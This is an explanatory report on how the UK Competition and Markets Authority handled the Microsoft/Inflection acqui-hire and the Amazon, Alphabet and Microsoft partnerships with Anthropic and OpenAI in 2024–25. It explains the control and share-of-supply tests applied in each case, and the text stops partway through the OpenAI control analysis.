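# How the UK's merger officials ruled on the big-tech and AI startup deals of 2024–25

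## Who decides on mergers at the CMA, and what they must decide

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, reviews mergers under the Enterprise Act 2002 and can block or unwind a deal that would harm competition in the UK. Between September 2024 and March 2025 it ruled on four deals between large technology companies and developers of AI models, none of them an ordinary takeover. In one, Microsoft had hired staff from Inflection, a startup with its own chatbot, and signed agreements with the startup. In the other three, a large company had invested in an AI developer and formed a partnership with it: Amazon and Alphabet (Google's parent) each with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Microsoft with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

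| Deal | Date of decision | Counted as a merger? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft / Inflection | 4 September 2024 | Yes | Cleared |
| Amazon / Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | No | Found not to qualify |
| Alphabet / Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | No | Found not to qualify |
| Microsoft / OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | No | Found not to qualify |

### The officials

All four cases ended at Phase 1, the first of two possible investigations. The CMA's board formally makes the Phase 1 decision but normally delegates it to a senior official, according to *UK merger control* (2022), a guide by the law firm Ashurst. In more complex cases, that official is the executive director in charge of mergers or one of the senior directors who report to that person (CMA, *Senior Directors of Mergers appointed*, 2018). The government has no part in a merger case unless ministers intervene on one of a few public-interest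 grounds, such as media plurality or financial stability.

Joel Bamford, the executive director, signed all four decisions. He had worked as an economist for the British government and New Zealand's competition regulator before he joined the CMA in 2016 as a director of mergers. He was Senior Director for Mergers from September 2018 to early 2022, and he led the investigations of the Sainsbury's/Asda supermarket merger and 21st Century Fox's bid for the broadcaster Sky. He then became a director at Fingleton, a firm that advises on regulation. The CMA announced his return in November 2023, and its official biography, *Joel Bamford*, dates his appointment to 12 February 2024, when the OpenAI case was already two months old. Since July 2024 he has also run the CMA's units for trade within the UK and for advice on public subsidies.

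In the CMA's register of board members' interests as of 22 May 2025, Bamford declared the Fingleton directorship as a role held within the past two years. He declared no financial or other relevant interests. Board members must include close family's relevant financial interests if they exceed a minimum value.

Two senior directors work under him. Sorcha O'Carroll, a former lawyer in private practice in Britain and Canada, took over Bamford's old post on 1 April 2022. The CMA described her as the decision-maker on complex Phase 1 cases. Naomi Burgoyne came to the CMA from the law firm Slaughter and May and led the investigation of the merger between the satellite companies Viasat and Inmarsat. She became the second senior director in January 2024, and the CMA also gave her the power to decide Phase 1 cases. Both oversee the merger teams' work in Phase 1 and Phase 2. The CMA's staff list of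 26 May 2026 still showed all three officials in their posts.

### From first interest to formal investigation

Companies in the UK generally do not have to tell the CMA about a merger, so the CMA has a mergers intelligence function, whose staff look for deals that nobody has notified. *Mergers* (2025), the CMA's guidance dated 19 December, explains this work and the rest of its procedure. That edition came out after the four rulings and cites the Inflection and OpenAI decisions as examples, so some of its wording reflects what officials learned from them.

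The CMA opens a case on its own initiative when it sees a "reasonable chance" that the deal would meet the test for a Phase 2 investigation. To meet that test, the CMA must have legal power to review the deal, and the deal must carry a realistic prospect of substantially lessening competition. A reasonable chance of finding such a prospect is a low bar, so the opening of a case is only weak evidence that a deal would harm competition.

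Next the CMA usually publishes an invitation to comment, which lets customers, rivals and other interested parties send in their views. In the Inflection case, the comment period ran from 24 April to 9 May 2024. Officials treat the replies with some care, since a rival may have commercial reasons to complain. They look for support in documents that companies wrote in the ordinary course of business. They can also compel companies to hand over documents and information, and a company that fails to comply risks a fine.

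The CMA does much of its work before any statutory time limit starts to run. In an extreme example, the *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), it invited comments on 8 December 2023, launched its formal inquiry on 4 March 2025 and announced its decision the next day. Under its current guidance, the CMA expects this preliminary stage to take no more than 40 working days in most cases.

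The formal Phase 1 investigation has its own limit, also 40 working days, which starts on the first working day after the CMA confirms that it has enough information. For Microsoft/Inflection, the CMA gave notice on 16 July 2024, and its *Merger Update* (2024) set a deadline of 11 September. The CMA reached its decision on 4 September, which was the thirty-fifth working day by the dates in its *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024). The CMA can stop the clock if a company fails to answer a formal request for information.

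During those weeks the case team tells the companies about any concerns that have come up. If the concerns are serious, it sends them an "issues letter" with the main arguments for a Phase 2 investigation and meets them to hear their reply. The decision-maker rules after an internal meeting.

### What makes a deal a merger

The ruling has two parts. The decision-maker must first decide whether the deal has created, or will create, a "relevant merger situation", the Act's term for a deal that the CMA has power to review. Such a deal must meet three conditions, which concern control, size and time.

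**Control.** Two or more enterprises must cease to be distinct, meaning they come under common ownership or control. An enterprise is all or part of a business's activities. It need not be a company, make a profit or own anything physical. Employees and their know-how can be enough if they allow a business activity to continue, but "bare assets" are unlikely to be. The CMA looks at the substance of what changes hands and gives little weight to the legal form.

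Control has three levels. The lowest is material influence, the ability to materially influence another business's commercial policy, such as its strategy, budget or choice of senior managers. An acquirer can have material influence without having used it. Holding more than 25% of the votes in a UK company usually confers it, because the holder can block the special resolutions that many important decisions need. Below 25%, the CMA looks for other factors, and it has only rarely found material influence in a holding of less than 15%. Board seats and contracts can contribute. For example, a lender might be able to threaten to withdraw a loan, or a supplier to cut off an input that the business could not readily buy elsewhere. Economic dependence contributes only if it gives the stronger party influence over strategic commercial decisions.

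The middle level, de facto control, is the ability to determine the other business's commercial policy in practice without a legal majority. A typical case is a shareholder with less than half of all the votes but more than half of those cast at meetings. The CMA concedes that no "bright line" separates this from material influence, so a good deal depends on the judgement of the official who decides. The highest level is a controlling interest, generally more than 50% of the voting rights.

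Each step up this ladder can create a new relevant merger situation, so a company that has long had material influence over a partner may face a fresh review when it gains de facto control. The CMA may also treat a series of transactions within two years as having all happened on the date of the last one, so that companies cannot escape review by buying control gradually.

The deal must also pass at least one of the tests for size or concentration in the UK. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 changed the thresholds for these tests from 1 January 2025.

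| Test | In 2024 | From January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover test | Target's UK turnover exceeds £70 million | Target's UK turnover exceeds £100 million |
| Share of supply test | The parties together supply or buy at least 25% of some good or service in the UK, and the deal adds to that share | The same, and at least one party has UK turnover above £10 million |
| Hybrid test | Did not exist | One party supplies or buys at least 33% of some good or service in the UK and has UK turnover above £350 million; the other has a connection with the UK |

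The CMA applied the older figures to Amazon and Anthropic, in a summary quoted in PYMNTS's *UK's CMA Decides Amazon-Anthropic Partnership Won't Lessen Competition in AI*. The CMA decided three of the four cases before the change and Microsoft/OpenAI two months after it.

An invented example shows how the share of supply test works. Suppose UK businesses spend £40 million a year on translation software. Alder sells £9.6 million of it (24%) and Birch sells £0.8 million (2%), and neither sells anything else in the UK. If Alder had bought Birch in 2024, their combined share of 26% would have met the test, even though Birch's turnover was far below £70 million. If Birch had sold nothing in the UK, the deal would have failed the test because Alder's share would not have grown, even if that share had been 60%. From January 2025, the original deal would fail too, because neither company's UK turnover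 exceeds £10 million. It would pass if Alder also earned £1 million a year from UK customers for an unrelated product, because its UK turnover would then be £10.6 million.

The hard part of the test is deciding what to count, and the CMA has wide freedom in doing so. It may use any reasonable description of a good or service, which need not match an economist's definition of a market. It may measure shares by value, quantity, capacity or number of workers, among other things. In a young industry where the parties had few sales to compare, it has counted employees. Sabre, a travel technology company, challenged the CMA's use of the test, and in 2021 the Competition Appeal Tribunal confirmed the CMA's broad discretion over the categories and held that no increase in share is too small to count.

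In 2024, a deal could still pass the share of supply test only if the parties supplied or bought the same kind of thing, so a deal between a supplier and its customer, with no overlap between their activities, could not pass. The hybrid test removes that requirement for large companies. If Alder had a third of the market and £400 million of UK turnover, the CMA could review its purchase of a business that had an office in Britain but sold nothing there, provided the deal gave Alder some level of control.

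The CMA can refer a merger to Phase 2 only before it takes place or within four months afterwards. If the companies complete a deal without publicising it, the four months start when the main facts become public or someone tells the CMA, whichever comes first. A mention in the press is not normally enough unless the buyer has also publicised the deal, for instance in a press release on its website. The CMA can extend the period, for example if the companies agree.

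### The competition question, and two ways for a case to end

A deal must meet all three conditions before the decision-maker considers the second part of the ruling, which is whether the merger may bring about a substantial lessening of competition in a UK market. Ashurst describes this as rivalry weakening so much that customers suffer, for example through higher prices, less choice or less innovation. At Phase 1, a "realistic prospect" of such harm is enough, and that can be well below a 50% chance.

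If there is no such prospect, the CMA clears the merger. If there is one, it must in principle refer the merger to Phase 2, although it may accept a remedy from the companies or decide not to refer the deal because the market is too small to justify the effort. In Phase 2, a group of three to five members of an independent panel takes over from the officials. The group decides both parts of the ruling afresh and applies a stricter standard to the second, under which harm must be more likely than not. In January 2026 the government proposed replacing this panel system and clarifying the tests for jurisdiction, according to White & Case's *CMA Charts a New Course for 2026/27*.

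If a deal fails any of the three conditions, the CMA records it as "found not to qualify" and does not consider the competition question. The companies may go ahead, just as they may after a clearance, and the press tends to report the two results in the same words. ABC News, for example, mistakenly called the Amazon/Anthropic decision a clearance in its headline, *Amazon's $4 billion partnership with AI startup Anthropic gets UK competition clearance*. A clearance is a finding that the merger raises no realistic prospect of substantial harm to competition, while a decision that a deal does not qualify contains no finding about harm. The CMA's own statistics, which O'Carroll presented in *UK merger control* (2026), list the two results separately. In 2024/25, the financial year of all four AI rulings, the CMA cleared 21 mergers unconditionally at Phase 1 and referred seven to Phase 2. Microsoft/Inflection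 was the only one of the four AI deals on which Bamford had to answer the competition question.

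## Why Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff counted as a merger

Inflection was two years old when Microsoft hired almost all of its staff in March 2024. Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman had founded it to make a "personal AI" for everyone. Its free chatbot, Pi, came out in May 2023 and ran on Inflection's own foundation model, a model trained on large amounts of data and suited to many uses. Microsoft had already invested in the company and given it a line of credit.

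### The deal

Microsoft announced the hiring on 19 March. Suleyman became chief executive of a new organisation within the company, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan became its chief scientist. The full text of the ruling, the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), describes four agreements that went with the job offers:

- **Licence.** Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property.
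- **Waiver.** In return for another payment, Inflection and its shareholders gave up any legal claims over the recruitment of the staff.
- **Credit.** Microsoft enlarged Inflection's line of credit and removed restrictions on how it could use the money.
- **Transitional support.** Some of the people who had moved would give Inflection engineering and technical help for a limited time.

The CMA removed the prices and the number of staff from the published text. Press reports, repeated in ITPro's *Microsoft swerves anti-trust probe over Inflection AI ‘arrangements’*, put the whole deal at about $650 million.

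Inflection continued as a separate company. It kept Pi and its intellectual property, appointed a new chief executive and turned to selling AI to businesses. Microsoft told the CMA that it had not wanted to buy the company outright, because it had its own chatbot, Copilot, and no use for Pi's users or brand. The CMA found that Microsoft's internal documents supported this account "to an extent", but that some pointed to further motives, which the CMA redacted.

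### How a team became an enterprise

Microsoft argued that it had recruited individuals on the open labour market rather than acquired an enterprise. Each had resigned and accepted an offer that didn't depend on how many colleagues accepted, and some people had stayed at Inflection or gone elsewhere. It said the licence only protected the new hires from lawsuits over using what they knew. They now worked on Copilot, while Inflection still ran Pi and controlled its future. Microsoft also argued that Inflection's consumer and business activities were inseparable, because Pi showed what the technology could do and business customers were to pay for it, and that this combined business had not continued inside Microsoft.

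The Supreme Court's 2015 SeaFrance judgment gave this position some support. The court distinguished a buyer that takes over a working business from one that gets no more than it could have got by buying equipment and hiring workers separately. The CMA therefore asked whether Microsoft had gained more than it could have by acquiring the same assets one by one, and whether the extra benefit came from the assets having been used together at Inflection. It looked for "economic continuity", that is, whether at least part of Inflection's activities had carried on within Microsoft.

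The CMA found continuity in the team that moved from Inflection to Microsoft. AI technology goes out of date quickly, so existing intellectual property soon loses its value unless people with the right expertise keep developing the product. Microsoft had gained a group with established projects, priorities and ways of working, which could start on Microsoft's products at once. The separate employment contracts did not change this "economic reality". Microsoft had made offers to all of Inflection's employees, and had done so only after the waiver was in place. The CMA also noted that Inflection's new staff had needed help from the people who had left.

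The licence strengthened the finding because it gave the team access to what it had built at Inflection. The product roadmap, Inflection's plan for its consumer products, also strengthened it. It was evidence that the same work was continuing under another name, which countered Microsoft's point about Copilot. The finding did not require the business arm to have moved too, because part of a business's activities can be an enterprise. The CMA redacted most of its evidence on the roadmap, including extracts from Microsoft's board papers and Suleyman's remarks to staff, so outsiders cannot check how closely the work at Microsoft followed the old plan.

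Microsoft had also gained access to computer clusters for AI work. The CMA counted this as part of the deal but did not need it to conclude that the deal involved an enterprise.

The enterprise in this case consisted of nearly all of Inflection's staff, their know-how and a licence to its technology. The CMA also wrote in its summary that acquiring a team without further assets "may" fall within its powers, and later, more firmly, that acquiring Inflection's core team and know-how "would be sufficient in itself". The firmer statement concerns one unusually complete transfer, and the result did not depend on it because Microsoft also had the licence. A company that hired half of a rival's engineers and licensed nothing could still argue that the ruling does not cover it.

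According to the law firm Weil, the CMA had never considered this kind of "acqui-hire", in which a company hires a startup's staff instead of buying the startup. Weil calls the ruling a significant expansion in how the CMA applies its powers, but adds that not every transfer of employees will count as a merger.

### Counting ChatGPT as Microsoft's

The deal failed the turnover test, so the CMA had to rely on the share of supply test, which requires the companies to have a combined share of at least 25% and the deal to increase that share. The CMA chose to measure shares by UK visits to chatbot websites in February 2024, the month before the deal. It used data on 14 chatbots from SimilarWeb, a web traffic analysis firm. The CMA published the shares as ranges, and the table shows the ranges for six of the chatbots.

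| Chatbot | February 2024 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 60–70% | 50–60% |
| Gemini/Bard (Google) | 10–20% | 10–20% |
| Character.ai | 5–10% | 5–10% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 0–5% | 5–10% |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | 0–5% | 0–5% |
| Pi (Inflection) | 0–5% | 0–5% |

The CMA put the combined share of ChatGPT, Copilot and Pi in February at 60–70%, including 0–5% from Pi. Copilot and Pi alone had at most 10%. On this measure, the deal met the share-of-supply test only because the CMA counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's. The CMA might have found another measure on which the deal would have met the test without ChatGPT, but it did not offer one.

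The CMA included ChatGPT because it found that Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI had given Microsoft material influence over OpenAI's policy. The CMA was still investigating that partnership at the time, and said in a footnote that it had not decided whether it could review it. These positions are compatible because material influence alone does not make a relevant merger situation. Still, the Inflection ruling relied on a finding for which the CMA had not yet published its full reasons. The law firm Macfarlanes notes that the CMA reached the same conclusion about 2019 in its later OpenAI decision.

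Microsoft also argued that the deal could not have increased its share of supply, because it had acquired no chatbot, users or user data. The CMA replied that the number of visits to Pi just before the deal was the best measure of the strength of the enterprise that had moved to Microsoft. This follows if the team was the enterprise, but it is awkward because Pi and its visitors stayed with Inflection.

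SimilarWeb's figures also left out visits through mobile apps, and Microsoft had picked the 14 chatbots on what it called an ad hoc basis. These gaps probably did not affect the result, because the missing chatbots would have needed more than twice as many visits as ChatGPT to bring the combined share below 25%.

The ruling also came within the time limit, which had been extended to 20 September. The companies had agreed to 20 extra working days, and the period from 9 May to 12 June did not count towards the limit because of failures to comply with the CMA's formal demands for information.

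### Why the CMA cleared the deal

The CMA judges a merger's harm by comparing it with the counterfactual, the situation that would have existed without the merger. Nobody proposed an alternative here, so the CMA used the conditions of competition before the deal, with Inflection still independent. This comparison was harder on Microsoft than one that assumed Inflection was already failing. The CMA considered Inflection's difficulties later, when it assessed how strong a competitor the startup was.

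The CMA examined two theories of harm, both about the loss of a direct competitor. It treated both markets as global and continued to count OpenAI's products as Microsoft's. Including OpenAI's products made the deal harder for Microsoft to defend on competition grounds, because it meant the deal joined Inflection to the market leader.

Inflection's consumer chatbot, Pi, ranked tenth of the 14 chatbots by UK visits, with far fewer than the ninth. Its visits hardly grew between January and April 2024, while those of many rivals rose significantly. The CMA put limited weight on shares of visits because the products were changing so fast, and asked whether Inflection could have become a stronger competitor.

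Pi's underlying model performed about as well as many rivals' on common benchmarks. Inflection's main selling point was Pi's emotional intelligence, its ability to talk with users in a more human style, and the company believed it led the field in this. Emotional intelligence could not be measured objectively, and the competitors that the CMA questioned disagreed about its value. One considered it very important for chatbots, while another thought it would remain a marginal advantage at best. Several expected it to matter more in future, but many said other chatbots also had it. Most could not judge Pi's emotional intelligence because they did not know the product well or had not evaluated it.

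The CMA also searched Microsoft's internal documents. It found few mentions of Inflection and no evidence that Microsoft was responding to the startup's plans, although Microsoft regularly tracked other competitors.

This is good evidence that Pi put little pressure on its rivals in early 2024, but weaker evidence about what the team might have built later. Two competitors named Inflection's engineers and managers among its main strengths, and one also mentioned Inflection's independence from the large technology groups. The CMA accepted that the team was talented, but concluded that Inflection did not have a strong capacity to innovate compared with its competitors and would probably keep struggling. Much of the evidence for those struggles is redacted. One visible part came from Microsoft, which had an interest in that conclusion as the acquirer. It submitted that Pi had too few users for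 subscriptions to fund the development of new models.

The team thus counted as an enterprise even though it was too weak to matter as a competitor. These findings are consistent because the law sets no minimum size for an enterprise, and skilled people may achieve more in a company with money and customers than in a small startup.

**Foundation models.** Inflection had also begun planning an "AI studio" to adapt its foundation model for business customers. The CMA found very few internal documents about the idea from before the deal, and those described it as secondary to the personal AI. Inflection had publicly advertised a waiting list for businesses, but Microsoft's documents contained no sign of a response.

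The CMA contacted potential customers but got limited evidence because the product barely existed. One had considered testing Inflection's model and said OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could offer comparable qualities, such as personality. Another saw nothing that made Inflection stand out. Some respondents thought emotional intelligence could be more valuable in customer service, but the CMA concluded that established suppliers were already developing similar features or could develop them. It found no realistic prospect of a substantial lessening of competition in either market.

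The CMA did not assess a third possible harm, to workers. In *Microsoft/Inflection*, Becker, Bien and Doganoglu (2025) argue that a hiring deal can weaken specialists' bargaining position by removing an employer that competes for them, even if they get a pay rise at first. In this case the risk was probably small in the short term, because the CMA had found strong competition for AI staff and large pay offers.

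### What the ruling means for later hiring deals

After the clearance, Bamford said it was important to be clear about where the CMA had jurisdiction over such arrangements, according to Computer Weekly. ABC News' *UK competition watchdog clears Microsoft's hiring of AI startup's core staff* compares the hiring to Amazon's 2024 deal with the startup Adept, in which Amazon hired the chief executive and key employees and licensed Adept's technology. In January 2026, Barron, Fjeld and Teo described combining hiring with licensing as an increasingly common strategy among large technology companies.

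One of the largest examples is Nvidia's $20 billion deal of December 2025 with Groq, which designs chips for running AI models. Nvidia got a non-exclusive licence and Groq's senior executives moved to Nvidia, according to International Business Times UK's *Nvidia's $20 Billion Groq Deal Fuels Fears of AI Chip Monopoly*. The US Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia chose this structure to avoid a merger review, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*. If a similar deal came before the CMA, officials following the Inflection reasoning would look at how much of the startup's working capability had moved. The case for calling it a merger would be weaker if only a few executives moved than if almost the entire staff did, though the licence might count for more if the technology stayed valuable for longer.

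The CMA has not yet published a second case of this kind. The list of Phase 1 decisions for 2025/26 that O'Carroll presented includes no deal centred on hiring an AI startup's team. Officials may still have examined such deals. The mergers intelligence staff reviewed 902 transactions that year, prepared briefing papers on 217 and called in 14 for investigation.

The European Commission and Germany's competition authority also accepted that hiring a company's staff could count as a merger, but neither ruled on whether the Inflection deal harmed competition. According to Becker and colleagues, the Commission regarded the deal as a merger but dropped its case after the EU's highest court ruled in another matter, Illumina/Grail. The German authority announced in November 2024 that taking over employees could be subject to merger control, but found that Pi had too few German users to meet the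 national threshold. If an authority did find harm, a ban would pose an unusual problem because it would stop people from taking jobs they wanted. Becker and colleagues suggest alternatives, such as requiring the buyer to lend some of the staff to a competitor for a few years or to license the technology those staff go on to develop.

The hybrid test in force since January 2025 could make the next such deal easier to review. It doesn't require the deal to increase the buyer's share of supply, so the argument over Pi's visits would not arise. The buyer's 33% share also doesn't have to be in the product that the startup sells. When S&P Global bought the satellite-data company ORBCOMM, the CMA used S&P's share of products that track liquefied natural gas, which it considered sufficiently relevant to ship-tracking data, according to O'Carroll. But the government confirmed in May 2026 that it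 would introduce a closed list of criteria for measuring shares of supply, The Global Legal Post reported. That list would determine whether officials could count web visits again.

The CMA might still miss such a deal. Since January 2025, companies it has designated as having "strategic market status" have had to report in advance some acquisitions of at least 15% of a company's shares or voting rights, according to WilmerHale's *UK Merger Control in 2024/25*. Hiring a team and licensing its technology does not trigger that duty, so the CMA's intelligence staff would have to find the deal themselves, as they did with Inflection.

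## How the CMA judged control in the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships

In the other three cases, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft had each given an AI developer money, compute (the computing capacity used to train and run AI models) and a way to sell its models to business customers, but no staff had changed employer. The CMA had to decide when this mix of investments and contracts amounts to control. According to Weil, the CMA had spent several years testing the limits of material influence on minority shareholdings, and the AI partnerships let it consider the role of contracts.

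The CMA had set out its approach in an earlier ruling, *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI*, which Bamford signed in May 2024. Microsoft had invested €15 million in Mistral, a French developer, and the CMA found that Microsoft did not have material influence over it, partly because Mistral got most of its compute elsewhere. But the CMA said a compute or distribution contract could confer material influence if it made a developer dependent on the supplier, for example through exclusivity or limits on how the developer may sell its technology.

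| Deal | Level of control | Size tests |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon / Anthropic | Undecided | Failed both turnover and share of supply |
| Alphabet / Anthropic | No material influence | Failed turnover; share of supply undecided |
| Microsoft / OpenAI | Material influence since 2019, but not de facto control | Undecided |

### Amazon and Anthropic

Amazon invested $1.25 billion in Anthropic in September 2023 and $2.75 billion in March 2024 through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. These shares would carry no votes. The CMA's ruling, *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), describes the contracts that came with the money. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, became Anthropic's primary cloud provider, and Anthropic agreed to use Amazon's own chips for future models. Anthropic also made a long-term commitment to offer its models on Bedrock, the AWS service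 through which customers use AI models, and licensed them for use in Amazon's products. These arrangements were all non-exclusive, so Anthropic could still buy compute and sell its models elsewhere.

Amazon also gained the right to consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues and to raise concerns with them. It disclosed these rights to the CMA in April 2024, in reply to an enquiry letter.

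Amazon consistently denied that it had material influence, and the CMA never decided whether it did. The CMA wrote that compute contracts, distribution contracts and consultation rights could in principle all contribute to such a finding. But the deal failed both size tests. Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million, which was too low for the turnover test. For the share of supply test, the CMA used information from the companies and from third parties to try different descriptions of what both companies sold and different ways of measuring shares. It found no combination that reached 25%, but it did not publish the ones it had tried.

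Three weeks earlier, the CMA had put Microsoft and Inflection's combined share above 25% by counting ChatGPT as Microsoft's. Amazon had no product as popular to add to Claude's small share. Amazon's strength in cloud computing did not help the CMA reach 25% either, because Anthropic had no cloud business to overlap with it.

In a LinkedIn post quoted by LBC, Bamford wrote that such reviews "help us to gain more clarity" about whether partnerships like this one could fall under UK merger rules. The Amazon ruling gave companies little clarity about control, because a developer with the same contracts and a larger UK business could not tell from it whether its investor had material influence.

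### Alphabet and Anthropic

The CMA did answer that question for Alphabet two months later. *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) refers to Alphabet as Google, the business that dealt with Anthropic. Google had bought non-voting shares in Anthropic several times and lent it money through notes convertible into more of those shares. Google also supplied compute, including access to its own chips, and sold Claude through Vertex AI, its counterpart to Amazon's Bedrock.

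A side letter first signed in October 2022 gave Google a right to consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. The CMA learned of it only in April 2024, during the Amazon inquiry.

Google had no votes and no right to appoint a director. The CMA also looked at Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors and whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic confirmed that, to its knowledge, no trustee worked or had ever worked at Google.

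The CMA accepted that consultation rights like Google's could help an investor influence a company's commercial policy. But other investors in Anthropic had the same or similar rights and might not want the same things as Google. The CMA reasoned in much the same way about Google's expertise and standing in the industry, which could have given its advice extra weight. Amazon also had considerable expertise, and most of the other shareholders were sophisticated investors or had technical knowledge.

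Anthropic also seemed to have arranged its compute, distribution and funding so that it would not depend on one company. Amazon was its main cloud provider, customers could get Claude through Amazon's Bedrock or directly from Anthropic, and a range of investors kept funding it. The CMA pointed out that a supplier can have material influence without exclusivity, so it also examined internal documents from Google and Anthropic. These showed many contacts between the two companies, mostly about technical matters such as carrying out the compute and distribution agreements. The CMA found no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests, and no term in the compute, distribution or funding agreements that required Anthropic to get Google's consent for a course of action.

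The documents are probably the best evidence in the ruling, because they could have revealed a source of influence that nobody had thought of. They are not conclusive, since an investor can have material influence without having used it. The argument about other suppliers and investors depends heavily on Amazon, so it is a poor guide to Amazon's own position. Amazon was the main cloud provider, and in September the CMA had left open whether Amazon had material influence.

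After the Mistral ruling, MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* criticised the dependency test as so vague and broad that it cast suspicion on almost any big-tech investment in an AI developer. The Alphabet ruling suggests the test is narrower in practice. A developer with two large suppliers, several sources of money and no need to ask permission is unlikely to meet it.

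The CMA did not decide whether Alphabet's deal with Anthropic passed the share of supply test, though it noted that the companies offered two of the world's leading foundation models. On the web-visit figures from the Inflection case, Google's and Anthropic's chatbots together had 10–25% of UK visits in February 2024 and 15–30% in April. Unlike Amazon's deal, Alphabet's might therefore have been large enough for the CMA to review, so the finding on influence mattered more.

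### Why the early OpenAI investments escaped review

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was older, larger and closer. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, an undisclosed sum in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. It invested again in October 2024 and remained OpenAI's largest investor. During the inquiry, Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019.

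This admission did not give the CMA power over the partnership, because the time limit for reviewing the 2019 deal had passed. The CMA could act only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

A footnote in the CMA's ruling, *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), explains why officials had not acted sooner. In 2019 the mergers intelligence staff did not think the investment merited an investigation, because the AI sector was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. On 1 February 2023 Microsoft sent them a briefing note about its new agreement with OpenAI. The CMA again decided not to investigate, because it thought Microsoft had probably had material influence over OpenAI since July 2019 and the new agreement had not changed this.

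The 2019 decision is hard to fault. OpenAI had no UK sales, so it could not have met the turnover test, and it would probably have failed the share of supply test too. By the time OpenAI mattered to UK customers, Microsoft had held its influence for several years, and the law does not let the CMA review an old deal merely because the target has grown.

The 2023 decision is more open to question. ChatGPT was two months old, Microsoft was investing $10 billion, and OpenAI had to get all its compute from Microsoft. The CMA would still have had to find de facto control if it had investigated, but OpenAI depended more on Microsoft then than it did in 2025. The CMA redacted much of the published evidence, and what remains is not enough to tell whether it would have reached a different result.

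### Sam Altman's dismissal and return

The CMA opened its case in December 2023 because of events at OpenAI the month before. On 17 November the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to lead a new research lab. On 20 November a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft publicly confirmed on 21 November that it would hire anyone who wanted to come. That evening OpenAI announced Altman's return and the replacement of much of the board.

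If Microsoft had brought about Altman's dismissal and the change of board at OpenAI, that would have been strong evidence of de facto control, but the CMA concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events". Microsoft had nothing to do with the dismissal and got less than an hour's notice before the public announcement. It then had very little direct contact with the board and dealt mainly with Altman and other senior people at OpenAI. Altman consulted Microsoft about the members of the new board, but it did not play a decisive role in choosing them.

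The CMA accepted that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support. Microsoft's offer of jobs presumably made the staff's threat more credible. But Altman, the other executives and the staff had also put pressure on the board, and OpenAI's own staff and executives had organised the petition. Microsoft's help may have been necessary but not sufficient, and a company that needs hundreds of other people to cooperate does not determine policy on its own.

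### Whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI

The CMA also looked at how the partnership worked in ordinary times. Microsoft had few formal rights in OpenAI's governance. It could generally vote only on the protections that financial investors usually have, and it could not appoint a director. The 2019 and 2021 agreements had allowed it to appoint one to the nonprofit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements dropped that right. After Altman's return, Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer, but it gave up that right in July 2024.

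In practice Microsoft's position was stronger. The CMA found cases in which Microsoft had used its role as OpenAI's largest funder to "exert considerable influence" over commercial policy, although the published text omits the details. Microsoft's financial influence had weakened by the time of the ruling. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, partly from other investors such as Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, and obtained a $4.4 billion credit facility from banks. The nonprofit's board had also grown from four members to ten, most of them independent.

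Microsoft could put more direct pressure on OpenAI through its supply of computing power. It had been OpenAI's exclusive supplier for years while OpenAI's needs grew rapidly. According to the CMA, Microsoft's conduct had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its products and to work with some companies that used other clouds.

On 21 January 2025, six weeks before the ruling, Microsoft announced looser terms for supplying OpenAI with computing power. Microsoft would have a right of first refusal on new capacity, so OpenAI could go elsewhere for whatever Microsoft did not supply. OpenAI could also build extra capacity with others, mainly for research and training. This allowed it to pursue Stargate, a joint venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX that planned to invest an initial $100 billion in data centres and other AI infrastructure. Microsoft remained the only supplier for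 OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their software. The CMA decided that Microsoft could still use its supply of computing power to exert a high degree of influence over OpenAI, but that OpenAI now relied on Microsoft less.

Microsoft also had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, with some exceptions, including technology related to artificial general intelligence. OpenAI kept the right to use its own technology, but the contracts restricted how either company could sell it. In early 2023, for instance, OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, but the collaboration did not go ahead. At about the same time, Apple approached OpenAI about putting ChatGPT features into its devices, and Microsoft seems to have been content for OpenAI to make a deal.

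There was also evidence of OpenAI's independence. OpenAI decided which models to develop. Microsoft pointed out that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Enterprise, a product aimed at Microsoft's business customers, and added features that worked with Google Drive, a rival to Microsoft's OneDrive.

OpenAI's account changed during the inquiry. At first it told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control. In September 2024 it described levers that Microsoft held over five critical inputs and gave examples of Microsoft using them. By then OpenAI was planning to restructure, and it told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use the restructuring to gain more influence. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to stress its dependence on Microsoft, and Microsoft had a reason to play it down. The CMA could compare both accounts with internal documents, some of which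 predated the inquiry.

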